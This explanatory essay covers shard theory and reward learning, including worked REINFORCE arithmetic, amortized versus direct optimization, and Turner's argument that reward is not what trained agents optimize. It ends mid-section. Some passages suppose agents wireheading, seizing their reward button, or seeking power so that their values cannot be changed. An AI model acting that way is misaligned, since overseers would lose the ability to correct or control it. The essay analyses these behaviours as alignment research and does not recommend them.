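# Shard theory: are learned values consistent, and what makes them so?

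## What is shard theory, and what does it set out to explain?

Shard theory is an account of how learning systems, including people and artificial neural networks, come to value things. Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and a few collaborators set it out in a series of online essays in 2022. Pope discussed an example in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want). Someone who is trying to eat well puts the Oreos in a cupboard because she knows she will eat them if they are on the table. She prefers being fit to eating biscuits when the packet is out of sight, but prefers the Oreo when one is in front of her. Pope interpreted this as different values being active in the two situations, with those active in the first leading her to arrange things so that nothing activates the others.

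Shard theory's central claim is that values in general are influences on decisions, created by past reinforcement and active only in some contexts. A person has many of them, and so, according to the theory, does a trained network. This raises the question of whether such a system keeps pursuing different things in different contexts or comes to act as though it had a single goal. If it keeps pursuing different things, a training process that instils some decent values among many odd ones has achieved something, because the decent ones will have some influence on what the system does. If it comes to act as though it had a single goal, training needs to have produced the right one.

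### Reward, policies and models of the world

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that learns when to turn on a heater. At each step, it observes a state (the room is at 65°F) and takes an action (heater on or off). It then receives a numerical reward, 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. At first the policy is random, and the temperature fluctuates. Over many rounds, the learning algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the policy, which settles on something like "heater on below 70°F, otherwise off".

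What the algorithm is looking for has an exact statement. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the best policy is the one that maximizes

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, works an example. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84, so the quicker route wins. Murphy adds that choosing a policy in this way is an instance of maximizing expected utility, the textbook standard of rational choice.

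Much of the dispute about shard theory starts from that remark. The formula defines a target for the learning algorithm but doesn't specify what the resulting policy computes. The thermostat's finished rule refers to the temperature and the heater, but not to reward. A rule that small has no room to represent reward, whereas a large network does, so the thermostat proves nothing about larger systems. It does illustrate the distinction between the quantity that training increases and whatever the trained system pursues.

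In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps. In the common policy-gradient methods, the algorithm works out which changes would have made the well-rewarded actions more likely, makes them, and repeats with new experience. Nobody writes the policy down, and it is hard to work out from the weights after training.

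A network may also acquire a world model, an internal representation of the current state of the world and how it would change if the network acted. A world model makes it possible to plan, which means comparing courses of action by their predicted results before taking any of them. Planning requires some way to score those results. In the classical theory, a utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better, and a rational agent picks the plan with the highest utility on average. Utility is easy to confuse with reward because both are numbers. Reward is a signal that arrives during learning, while a utility function, if the system has one at all, is part of the system and guides its choices whether or not any reward is coming.

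### Training a language model

Language models undergo reinforcement learning late in training, after a long phase called pretraining. In pretraining, the network learns from a very large body of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages of training, replied to the same words with two sentences on Bush and his dates in office.

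The later stages begin with instruction tuning, in which the network imitates examples of good answers, and continue with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its score serves as the reward. In a newer variant, a program determines the reward by checking the answer, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. In the basic setup, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is one action, and a single reward covers all of it. Trainers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward if the network drifts far from where it started.

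Shard theory traces values to past reinforcement, but in a language model, reinforcement acts on a network that has already learned concepts and human habits of expression from pretraining. Reinforcement can also be a small part of the training that follows. The Tülu 3 recipe used about a million examples for instruction tuning and about a million pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but only around 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning in its final stage. Pope does not see this as a problem for the theory. He argued on AXRP that the brain learns in much the same way, gaining most of its competence by predicting its own sensory input, while a comparatively small amount of reinforcement directs the result. He conceded that reward acts on the brain throughout life, whereas the usual recipe for language models saves it for the end.

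### Shards and subshards

Pope and Turner define a shard as a set of contextually activated computations that influence decisions and stem from similar past reinforcement events. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, illustrates this with a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward circuitry. Credit assignment, the process that determines which earlier computations to strengthen, then reinforces the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts become more likely in similar circumstances, and a friendship shard begins to form.

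The smallest unit in shard theory is a subshard, which is a single circuit. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory: An Overview*, gives the example of a circuit that makes a baby reach for bright red discs because some of them have turned out to be lollipops. A typical shard consists of many such circuits chained together. If crying has tended to bring a red disc within reach, the crying circuit and the reaching circuit link up, and the combination responds to more situations than the reaching circuit did alone.

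Shards therefore vary widely in sophistication. The simplest consist of a trigger and a fixed movement. At the other end, Udell describes a student who turns down her best law school offer, including the money that came with it, because she dislikes an egotistical streak in herself and expects that life in a big firm would feed it. This decision requires planning and a forecast of how her values would change. The context that activates a shard can also be internal. Pope gives the example of an influence that becomes active when a person is thinking rudely and pushes their next thought in a kinder direction.

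Pope and Turner deny that most shards are full subagents with their own beliefs and plans. They think most shards do no searching of their own and only bias the thinking of the system they belong to. Udell treats the large shards as more like agents, modeling them as players in a negotiation. The difference matters for coherence because shards would have to be more than reflexes to strike bargains with each other.

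The definition also covers much more than the ordinary word "value". Turner has counted among his own values a narrow aversion to taking COVID tests, left over from when a positive result sent him into isolation alone. He admits that this breadth has a drawback. Critics add that the definition is too loose to identify a shard in a given network.

### Where the theory came from

Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Turner developed the idea in early 2022 because they were dissatisfied with arguments about AI risk that started from the question of what single goal an advanced system would have. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) is a sequence of twelve essays begun that July, with Charles Foster and Logan Smith as the other credited authors. One essay argues that reward is not what a trained system optimizes, another that evolution is a bad analogy for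 AI training, and a later one sketches how to train an AI that values diamonds. Udell's overview came out of a research training scheme where some of the participants worked as "Team Shard". Udell guesses that the attempt will probably fail, but recommends it because the relation between reinforcement and learned values has had little study.

In the narrow sense, shard theory is a theory of human values. It assumes that most of the brain's learning machinery starts out more or less random, and that the brain learns by prediction and by reinforcement. In the broad sense, it is a way of thinking about which values an AI will learn from a given course of rewards in training. Pope and Turner wanted to keep the name for the human theory and to speak of "insights from shard theory" elsewhere, but others have come to use it in the broad sense too. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Shard Theory* (2026)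 defines it as an alignment research programme on how training variables relate to the learned values of reinforcement-learning agents.

Pope explained on AXRP why he wanted the two together, comparing alignment to copying a painting. A photograph captures everything the photographer thought to measure, and does so more accurately than a painter could. But a second painter would also reproduce, without trying, some properties that might turn out to matter, such as the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint. Nobody has a complete list of what human values contain, so Pope would rather reproduce the process that creates them than specify the result. His argument requires the two learning processes to be alike in the relevant ways, which is disputed. The wide theory does not require this similarity. If the brain turned out to have many values built in, the human theory would be in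 serious trouble, but a network that starts from random weights might still acquire shards.

### Three rival pictures

Shard theory would lead us to expect the dieter to hide the Oreos. Her behavior is harder to explain on the obvious alternative, that she is a single utility maximizer, an agent with one fixed ranking of outcomes that searches well for the highest-ranked outcome it can reach. If she gave the biscuit one fixed value and her fitness another, she could weigh the two and eat or abstain accordingly. Hiding the packet would gain her nothing, since an ideal maximizer choosing alone is never better off for having removed an option.

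A defender can reply by giving the utility function a penalty for the effort of resisting temptation, which makes hiding the biscuits rational again. Pope answers that such repairs are always available, and that one can equally well describe a brick as maximizing its compliance with the laws of physics. He also notes that machine learning researchers can sometimes write down an "energy function" for a network such that minimizing it reproduces the network's output exactly. Mathematically, this function is very close to an objective, but it is no more informative about the network's goals than the weights are. These points refute the argument that people must have a utility function because their behaviour fits one. A simple, informative function might still fit well enough, but we would need evidence to show that it does.

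Udell's law student is weaker evidence than the Oreos, because her caution fits both shard theory and utility maximization. It is hard to explain with a model in which utility can never change, but a maximizer that foresaw a threat to its goal would also protect that goal. Udell is less opposed to utility functions than Pope is, and suggests that shards are what such functions look like in trained agents of limited size. A complete ranking of possible worlds is far too big for a brain, so the brain keeps a few terms of the utility function, each tied to things it can recognize.

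A model of the mind as a committee of rational subagents can explain the Oreos example more easily. The dieter and the glutton each have a utility function, and the outcome depends on which of them is in control. Shard theory also divides the mind into parts, but it assumes they are much less rational. A small child's juice shard, for example, might activate only when the child sees one kind of bottle, and then just repeat a strategy that worked before. Members of a committee can also have innate desires that came from evolution, whereas every shard has to come from past reinforcement. The distinction between the two models isn't sharp, because some committee models include members that act only from habit, and Udell's bargaining shards are hard to tell apart from subagents.

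The third picture, and the closest to shard theory, comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (revised 2026) divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up over 90 per cent of the brain's volume, and a Steering Subsystem, which is basically the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Learning Subsystem's output is useless at first and improves with experience, while the genome specifies the Steering Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem produces some behaviour directly. In mice, for example, a circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, usually a bird, connects directly to a circuit for running away. Its larger job is to send the signals, including reward, that train the Learning Subsystem. Humans and squirrels have broadly similar learning machinery, but squirrels bury nuts partly because their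 brainstems reward them for it.

Byrnes and the shard theorists both treat adult goals as largely learned. Byrnes thinks that wanting to get out of debt, for example, comes from innate drives interacting with learned concepts. They appear to disagree about how much is innate. Byrnes places the drives behind love, guilt and the sense of fairness in the Steering Subsystem, while the baby in the shard theorists' example has a hardwired reward for sugar and has to learn to listen to adults.

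The gap is narrower than it first appears, because Byrnes more or less accepts that only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions are innate. For example, he regards the grimace of disgust and the feeling that goes with it as innate, but the concept of disgust and most of its triggers as learned. The remaining question is how rich the innate rewards are. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* recounts a 2016 proposal that evolution built many highly specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex. If that is right, the genome may do much to shape human values even though each person learns them afresh. Dividing the brain into a part that steers and a part that learns does not settle whether the learned goals are consistent with one another.

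### Nine claims that can come apart

In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher outside the group, broke shard theory into nine theses. He warned that he was probably misrepresenting its proponents in places, but the list has stuck, and *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a later forum question, takes it as the starting point. In paraphrase:

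1. Shards are a good model of what agents consist of.
2. Shards mostly concern things in the agent's world model, such as juice, and only rarely raw sensations or reward.
3. Active shards bid for plans, in ways that reinforcement learning has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor guide to what the agent ends up optimizing.
5. Shards that plan strategically will take power from the rest.
6. Which values form depends heavily on the path that training takes, and rather little on the network's architecture.
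7. Trainers can reliably shape the final values by changing the schedule of rewards.
8. Goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit in new situations of a goal that only coincided with the rewarded one in training, is not a problem for alignment.
9. The theory is a good model of how human values form.

The eighth thesis depends on the seventh and seems perverse without it. If trainers understood value formation well enough, they could use rewards to produce good values even if the reward function did not describe those values. A reader can reject both theses and still accept the first four. Chan sympathized with the wish to model what goes on inside agents, but doubted that shards are the right unit for doing so and expected the seventh thesis to be very hard to put into practice.

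Theses 1 and 4 are often held together but are logically independent. Training could leave a network with exactly one goal, a proxy that happened to accompany reward, and Udell lists this possibility among the competing theories. Thesis 4 would be true of that network and thesis 1 false, so evidence that a system does not pursue reward is not by itself evidence that its values are a patchwork. Thesis 6 also leaves open whether values are consistent, since a perfectly consistent set could depend on the order of early experiences just as an inconsistent one could.

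Theses 1, 3 and 5 matter most for coherence, the degree to which choices across contexts fit a single stable ranking of outcomes. Thesis 1 makes some inconsistency the natural starting point, though how much survives also depends on slack, which is how far a policy can fall short of the maximum reward and still get through training. Under thesis 3, coherence depends on how the planner combines the shards' bids. A planner that weighed bids the same way in every context could produce fairly consistent behavior from many shards, but Chan could not find a specific claim in the theory about how the weighing works.

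The fifth thesis is in tension with the first. A health shard that looks ahead can steer a person away from the sweet shop, so the shard for sweets never becomes active there and gets no further reinforcement. If that continues long enough, a few far-sighted values may govern most of the person's behavior. Udell thinks that perfect negotiation among shards would look roughly like maximizing one blended utility function. Pope told Filan that he used to expect shards to make all the mutually beneficial trades open to them, but had come to doubt it. The shards would have to predict every context the system would meet, which probably takes far more computation than anything could carry out.

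## How could reinforcement turn rewarded behaviour into values?

Pope and Turner explain the process with the example of a baby and a pouch of juice. The baby is born with circuitry that delivers a reward when its tongue detects sugar, but it knows almost nothing about the world. At some point it flails and happens to bring a pouch to its mouth, and the taste of the juice triggers the reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the computations that were running just beforehand, including those that turned the sight of the pouch into an arm movement. The next time the baby sees a pouch, it is slightly more likely to reach for it. After enough repetitions, it develops a reflex to grab a pouch in front of it, and this reflex is the first subshard of a juice shard.

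In *An ML Interpretation of Shard Theory*, Beren Millidge (2023) half-jokingly compared shard theory to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained conduct by the rewards and punishments that had followed it. Turner rejected the comparison in the comments. If a man puts his hand on a hot stove while somehow convinced that he is riding a bicycle, Turner expects him to become averse to cycling, because credit assignment can work only on his mental state, which was about bicycles.

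Another commenter replied that some behaviourists do take the learner's state of mind into account. The animal-training book *Don't Shoot the Dog* describes an Arabian mare who had worked out that a click meant grain and that her ears had something to do with it. She tried one ear forward and one back, then the reverse, then flopped both out to the sides. Finally she pricked both at once, heard the click, and knew what to do from then on. Dolphins in the same book earned fish for doing anything new and began inventing tricks, so they had learned something more general than any of the tricks that earned them fish. These are a trainer's anecdotes, but they give reason not to infer a learned value from the rewarded movements alone.

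### The arithmetic of one update

REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient rule, and small enough to work through by hand. After the policy takes action *a* in situation *s* and receives reward R, the rule changes the weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ + α R ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The weights move further when the step size α or the reward is larger, and a reward of zero leaves them unchanged.

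Suppose the baby has two options, reaching and looking away. The network computes a raw score for each, called a logit, and turns the two logits into probabilities:

P(reach) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_reach − z_away))

Both logits start at 0, so both probabilities start at 0.5. The gradient for the logit of the action taken is one minus that action's probability, and the gradient for the other logit is minus the other action's probability. With a step size of 1 and a reward of 1, the first rewarded reach adds 0.5 to the logit for reaching and subtracts 0.5 from the other. The gap is now 1 and the probability of reaching is 0.73. A second rewarded reach moves each logit by only 0.27, because the probability of reaching was already high, and raises that probability to 0.82.

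To cover more than one situation, we can make each logit a weighted sum of features, where a feature is something the network has detected about its surroundings. Suppose the baby first reached in a context with four equally strong features: a pouch, a parent, a high chair and morning light. A second context has the same pouch and parent, but a sofa and lamplight instead of the high chair and morning light. If we scale each list of features to length 1, their overlap (the dot product of the two lists) is 0.5, so a change to the logits in the first context carries over to the second at half strength.

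| Rewarded reaches so far | Logits in first context | P(reach), first context | P(reach), second context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.77, −0.77 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The baby has never done anything in the second context, and it already leans towards reaching there. This is a cached behaviour, a response that past learning has stored and that context triggers, without a fresh search over consequences. Nothing in the calculation of 0.68 involves sugar or reward. Leon Lang, in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, draws out a consequence by imagining that someone replaces the reward function with one that never rewards anything. Under some algorithms the policy then simply freezes. In the example R becomes 0, every update becomes 0, and the baby goes on reaching with probability 0.82 for ever. (Many versions of the rule subtract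 a baseline, such as the average reward so far, and would weaken the habit for a while. The example has no baseline.)

The baby's reaching generalizes to contexts that share features with the rewarded one, even if those features had nothing to do with the reward. A third context with the high chair and the morning light but no pouch also has an overlap of 0.5, so the baby would reach there with the same probability of 0.68. The baby can't learn from two rewarded reaches in one setting that the pouch was the part that mattered. Over many reaches in many rooms, the pouch gets credit every time, while the chair and the light get it only occasionally. If a trainer always offered the pouch in the same chair, the baby would also become partly attached to chairs.

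The features are also the learner's own representation of the situation. In Turner's stove example, if the man's brain represents a hot stove as a bicycle, the update changes the weights on the bicycle features.

The probability of looking away has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18, although the baby has never tried it. Even if looking away would have earned ten times the reward, the rule could not take that into account, because R enters only for actions the policy samples. An unsampled action's probability can still change through the weights it shares with others, as happened in the second context. Much of shard theory rests on the point that only the rewards a learner actually receives shape its policy, even when larger ones were available.

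Luck also affects which behaviour is strengthened. If reaching and looking away both earned a reward of 1, the probability of whichever the baby happened to pick first would rise to 0.73. The effect averages to zero over the two possible first picks, but each baby makes only one of them and comes to favour that action. Lang describes a similar case, in which an agent does something useless shortly before something that works, and credit assignment strengthens both. He counts this against his own definition of a shard as a set of computations that were useful for getting reward, since the useless action is now part of the agent but belongs to no shard. Pope and Turner's definition requires only that the computations stem from similar past reinforcement, so it covers the useless action, but it also covers nearly everything else that reinforcement does.

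### From a reflex to a plan

Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict its own senses, and so acquires a world model. Soon it can represent the pouch as still being there when the pouch is behind its back. That representation shares features with the situations in which reaching was rewarded, so the juice shard activates with no pouch in sight, and the baby turns round. The shard's trigger has changed from a pattern on the retina to a concept, "juice nearby", which either a glimpse of foil or a noise from the kitchen can activate.

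An arm movement doesn't help when the juice is in the next room. A computation that uses the world model, and favours crawling because crawling leads to the juice, works in far more situations than any fixed movement, so it gets credit more often. A commenter on Lang's essay argues more generally that shards are most effective at steering towards the things that reinforced them when they are sensitive to the causal link between a choice and its result. He therefore expects advanced AIs to care about outcomes, among other things.

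In longer sequences, it is harder to assign credit to the early steps. Plain REINFORCE does this crudely, using the reward at the end to strengthen every action that came before it. Actor-critic methods add a second learned function, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. An action is then strengthened immediately if it leads to a situation with a higher estimate than the previous one, so crawling through the kitchen door can earn credit before the baby has tasted anything. But the critic generalizes from experience just as the policy does, and its estimates can be wrong. If they are too high, an agent may learn to pursue things that never brought any reward, which Lang notes could be good or bad from the trainer's point of view.

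Pope and Turner say that the baby comes to value juice rather than reward because the reward strengthened computations that ran before it arrived, and these concerned pouches, hands and doorways. The baby has no concept of its own reward circuitry, so it had no thoughts about reward to strengthen. When it later becomes able to plan, its juice shard evaluates plans by whether the world model predicts they will lead to juice.

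The arithmetic supports this for a learner that, like a baby, starts with no concept of reward. It doesn't guarantee the same result for a learner that already has that concept when reinforcement starts, because the rule would credit a feature such as "this will score well" as readily as it credits the pouch. Whether this happens in AI training is disputed.

A learned value can also lose its connection to whatever first produced it. Lang imagines someone who acquires a desire to see apples, which at first gets them plenty of apples. Later they come to value art, and the two desires combine to make them buy paintings of apples. A shard's computation was useful for getting reward in the past, but the definition of a shard doesn't require that it still is.

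By now the baby has other shards, for toys and for the company of adults. It sets off towards the pouch, notices an adult, turns, remembers the pouch and turns back, and ends up with neither. A plan that keeps changing is bad for every shard involved, so reinforcement favours making plans that several active shards can support to the end. Pope and Turner call the shards' influence on the plan "bidding". An active juice shard acts in ways that have tended to make plans leading to juice more likely, and perhaps plans without juice less likely.

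Bidding is a learned habit like the others, although the word misleadingly suggests a calculating buyer. If recalling a memory of drinking juice has tended to tip planning towards juice, reinforcement will have strengthened the circuit that recalls the memory at such moments. Reinforcement will not have strengthened a way of influencing planning that has never occurred, even if it would work better.

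### Stored answers and fresh searches

Millidge was at first puzzled that a system trained to maximize reward should merely repeat what had earned reward before. He resolved the puzzle with a distinction from statistics, which he sets out at length in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written as part of his work at that AI safety company. A direct optimizer searches at the moment of choice. Faced with situation *s*, it computes

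a* = argmaxₐ U(s, a)

which means that it works through the available actions and takes the one with the highest score U. A chess program that builds a tree of moves and replies before each move does this, and with more time it can search deeper and play better.

An amortized optimizer does its searching beforehand. Training takes many problems xᵢ with good solutions yᵢ and finds the weights φ that make a function f reproduce the solutions with the least total error L:

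φ* = argmin_φ Σᵢ L(f_φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Solving a new problem then takes one evaluation of the function. This is called amortized optimization because the computation used in training is spread over all the later uses. The baby with its table of probabilities is a very small amortized optimizer. Reinforcement learning has no list of right answers to learn from, so policy-gradient methods sample actions and weight them by reward, which makes the updates noisy.

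Given enough computing power, a direct optimizer can learn chess from the rules alone, while an amortized one has to see millions of games. In a new situation, the direct optimizer may do something unlike anything it has done before, whereas the amortized one extrapolates from its training and tends to stay close to its earlier behaviour. Even with unlimited computing power, the direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while the amortized one would find the best description of the solutions in its data. Millidge gives the example of a language model trained on the internet of 2022 and asked for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment. A better model of its training data would produce a better imitation of what people in 2022 might guess such a book contained.

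On this reading, shard theory mostly describes amortized agents. Reward shapes such an agent's behaviour during training, and the agent then acts on a learned function that generalizes from that behaviour. By contrast, a direct optimizer that scores its options by expected reward does have reward as its target. Millidge concludes that shard theory is an implicit bet that advanced AI will look more like today's model-free agents (those that learn a policy without planning through a model of the world) than like AlphaGo, the Go program that searches ahead. He thinks this is a fairly good bet, since search takes a great deal of computation in open-ended settings.

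But most capable planners are hybrids that combine stored answers with search. AlphaGo and EfficientZero, a later game-playing system, use a learned function to suggest promising moves or estimate the value of a position, and then search from there. People are hybrids too. According to a large cognitive science literature cited in Conjecture's account, they act almost entirely from habit when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, but can plan when a problem is new and they have the energy. Millidge expects the first very general AI systems to be hybrids that rely mainly on stored answers, though he says he is highly uncertain. One contributor to *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* thinks shard theory suits animals better than adult humans, which is roughly what one would expect if it describes habit rather than planning.

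The baby starts with a reflex, which is pure amortization. By the time it compares routes to the kitchen, it is also doing some direct optimization, and reinforcement has cached habits of steering a search as well as habits of movement. Evidence that a policy stores its responses is therefore good evidence about the early stages of the baby's story but weaker evidence about the later ones.

Training might also produce a direct optimizer, which searches for each answer afresh, without anyone having designed it. This could happen if such a search is the best way to produce the right answers. Millidge thought it would be hard within a single pass through current networks, which has a fixed number of steps and no loops, though others doubt that anyone knows what a search procedure requires. A language model that writes out a chain of thought has more room to search, because each pass can use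 what earlier passes wrote down. Millidge regards this as a very basic form of planning.

Amortization explains why a network would store responses, but not why it would store them in separate pieces. Millidge's best guess is that shard theory makes an empirical claim that training tends to build loosely coupled circuits, each for some behaviour that earned reward, and that each circuit becomes active to the degree that the present situation resembles the ones in which it formed. He also describes two alternatives. A network could have separate circuits for interpreting the situation and then settle on one action, so that the competition would be among perceptions. Or one big circuit could produce all the responses, with each reward slightly adjusting all of them at once. The two-action example caches and generalizes with a single set of weights that has no separable parts, so those properties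 can't establish that a network contains shards. To establish that, researchers would have to look inside trained networks.

### Actors and graders

Lang also lists the claim that reinforcement learning creates "actors, not graders". A grader is an internal evaluation that the agent tries to maximize when it decides what to do. According to the claim, policy-gradient training creates drives that led to reward in certain contexts and now generalize to others, and by default it does not create a grader, whether a copy of the reward function or some objective of the network's own.

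Turner illustrates why this would matter with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to take school seriously. One cares only about doing what his mother would judge to be hard work, and the other cares about working hard. As the first child gets cleverer, he can think of more ways to make her believe he is working hard when he isn't, so she has to be able to judge every scheme he might think of correctly. The second child has no reason to look for such schemes, because he wants to do the work.

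An agent that searches widely for the plan it rates highest tends to overrate the plan it chooses, because the search favours plans whose ratings are mistakenly high. This is known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose several plans are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If it picks the best-looking of three, it overrates its choice by 0.85 on average, and if it picks from a thousand, by about 3.2. Turner thinks that people mostly escape the worst of this because they consider few plans and their values influence which ones they think of. On his view, people use their values to guide their search for plans, rather than trying to find the plan those values would rate highest.

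Taken literally, the slogan is false for much of reinforcement learning. Lang thinks it is about right for plain policy gradients, but notes that MuZero, which plans with a learned model of its game, seems to search for the actions with the highest predicted value. A commenter on his essay agrees that some methods train a grader and that AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo, uses one while it plays. The commenter defends a narrower claim, that training does not generally create "grader-optimizers", agents whose thinking is mainly about the grader. A chess system of this kind would focus on its evaluation function instead of things like pressure on the opponent's queen, which an ordinary chess system considers. In another exchange, Lang agreed that he had misunderstood Turner's claim.

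The narrower claim is more plausible but establishes less. Turner has sketched in code how an agent with a diamond shard might plan. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five modifications at a time, adopts the first that leads to more predicted diamonds, and stops when it can find no improvement. The shard scores the predicted consequences of each plan, so it is a grader in the ordinary sense. Turner answers that the agent plans for the sake of diamonds and uses the score only as a tool. This difference in motive removes any reason to look for plans that fool the score. But the optimizer's curse depends on how many plans the agent compares and how badly it can misjudge them. An agent that loved diamonds for their own sake and compared a billion plans would still tend to pick one that it had overrated. To avoid this, it needs to search narrowly or be careful about which plans it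 trusts, whether or not we call its shard a grader.

Lang's contrast between local action and planning for outcomes is more useful here, because it concerns how the agent makes its choices. He calls the agent at one extreme deontological. During training it acts more or less at random, and whatever leads to a highly rated state gains strength in that context. These responses grow into something like a forest, where the trunks are actions that immediately precede a reward and the branches are actions that lead towards a trunk from states further away. An agent on a branch does the locally sensible thing without needing to know what lies at the bottom, and insofar as it cares about anything, it cares about doing that. Steps that were only means to a reward during training may come to function as ends. In the baby's case, crawling through the kitchen door could become attractive for its own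 sake.

The consequentialist agent, at the other extreme, predicts outcomes, searches for the plan with the best ones and carries it out. Lang can see why such a policy would earn more reward, but finds it hard to say how plain policy gradients would produce it. He asks how credit assignment would improve a search procedure instead of adding another local rule, and what would determine which few outcomes the agent searched for. He also suspects that an agent that planned well for a few outcomes closely tied to reward would gradually unlearn its older rules, since they would be redundant or even get in the way. Its behaviour would then depend on very few goals, and a small change in any of them could have an enormous effect. An agent with many local rules is less vulnerable, because damage to some of them leaves most of the others as they were.

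### What is a bid?

Pope and Turner's baby lies somewhere between these extremes, and its position depends on how bids work. Lang offers the most definite version. Several circuits run side by side without interfering, and each gives a number to every available action. The last layer of the network adds the numbers up and converts the totals into probabilities:

π(a | s) ∝ exp( b₁(a, s) + b₂(a, s) + … )

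where bₖ(a, s) is the bid of shard *k* for action *a* in situation *s*. This is precise enough to test, but it describes bids for actions, with no planner involved. A commenter on Millidge's essay understands the theory as allowing for both. A reflexive shard, such as one for licking lollipops, bids for an output directly. Others bid for control of a small search module, which then chooses whatever scores best according to the competing shards. If that is right, the active shards jointly supply the module with something very like a grader, which may differ from one context to the next.

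Lang considers the version with a planner much less formalized. Besides the missing rule for weighing bids, Chan found no specific claim about what form the bids take or how the planner works. Millidge is unsure what it would mean for shards to form a coalition. He speculates that the early part of one circuit might help activate another, until the two always fire together and perhaps merge.

These gaps limit what the theory can predict. Lang fully accepts that reinforcement learning produces what Pope and Turner call shards, but says that for plain policy gradients he struggles to derive any prediction from the definition that is both falsifiable and non-obvious. Saying that actions become more likely after reinforcement is close to restating the learning rule. He thinks the idea works better as a way of thinking that leads people to ask which computations a given course of training would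 strengthen.

Shard theory doesn't specify how bids combine, so two people could agree about every shard in a baby's head and still disagree about where it will go. Suppose the juice shard bids 2 for going to the kitchen, while the toy shard and the shard for adult company each bid 1.5 for staying in the playroom. If bids add up, as in Lang's version, the playroom gets 3 against the kitchen's 2, and the baby stays with probability 0.73. If the strongest single bid wins, the baby goes to the kitchen.

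## Do trained systems come to aim at reward itself?

Credit assignment could not strengthen thoughts about reward in the baby with the juice pouch, because the baby had none. In 2022, Turner argued that something similar holds for artificial agents, and that reward is therefore not the optimization target of a trained system. He was responding to a common argument about AI risk, that a capable enough agent trained by reinforcement will try to maximize its reward and so will wirehead, which means seizing control of whatever delivers the reward and triggering it repeatedly.

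Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably makes choices like "reward but no task completion" over "task completion but no reward". If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. The definition covers only choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally or searching for ways to get it. One would expect the motive behind such choices to be reward-seeking, which means the agent acts because it expects reward, even when it accomplishes no task.

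### Turner's argument

Turner did not number his premises, but the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Reward affects a policy only through the learning rule, which strengthens the computations that led to the reward.
2. Early in training, those computations concern the task. A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements.
3. The robot's first values are therefore about rubbish, and they shape its later decisions.
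4. When the robot learns that pressing a certain button delivers reward, it judges the plan of pressing it by the values it already has. It foresees that pressing would reinforce button-pressing and that it would then put away less rubbish, so it leaves the button alone.
5. Reward does not become its main goal, though a weaker interest in reward may form alongside the others.

Nobody disputes that reward works through the learning rule, but the claim that early computations concern the task is an empirical guess. Turner defends it by imagining a robot that is rewarded for putting rubbish away in a blue room. Nobody expects the robot to start out putting rubbish away because this leads to blue walls, and he sees no better reason to expect it to start out doing so because this leads to reward.

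Refusing to press the button requires the most of the robot, because it has to foresee how the reward would change it and care enough about rubbish to want to avoid that change. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason. Pope added that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. He counted this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but the two would look the same until the robot controlled the button and didn't press it.

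In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used refinement PPO.

### Systems that search

The restriction matters because some agents do search for whatever scores highest. Lang's example was MuZero, and one of Turner's critics pressed the point with its predecessor AlphaZero. At each step of its search, AlphaZero explores the move

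a = argmaxₐ [ Q(s, a) + u(s, a) ]

where Q is the average value of the positions it has reached through that move, and u is a bonus for moves it has tried less. The critic argued that the neural network, which estimates those values, is only a cache for the search. With enough search its errors wash out, and the system converges on the moves that are best for the true reward, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Go programs of this type will give up territory when they are ahead in order to make victory safer, because the reward depends on winning and takes no account of the margin.

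Turner replied that AlphaZero searches using a learned estimate, not the reward signal, and could still be aiming at something that correlated with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. He accepted that reward would be the target if a system chose its actions mainly by searching on the reward directly.

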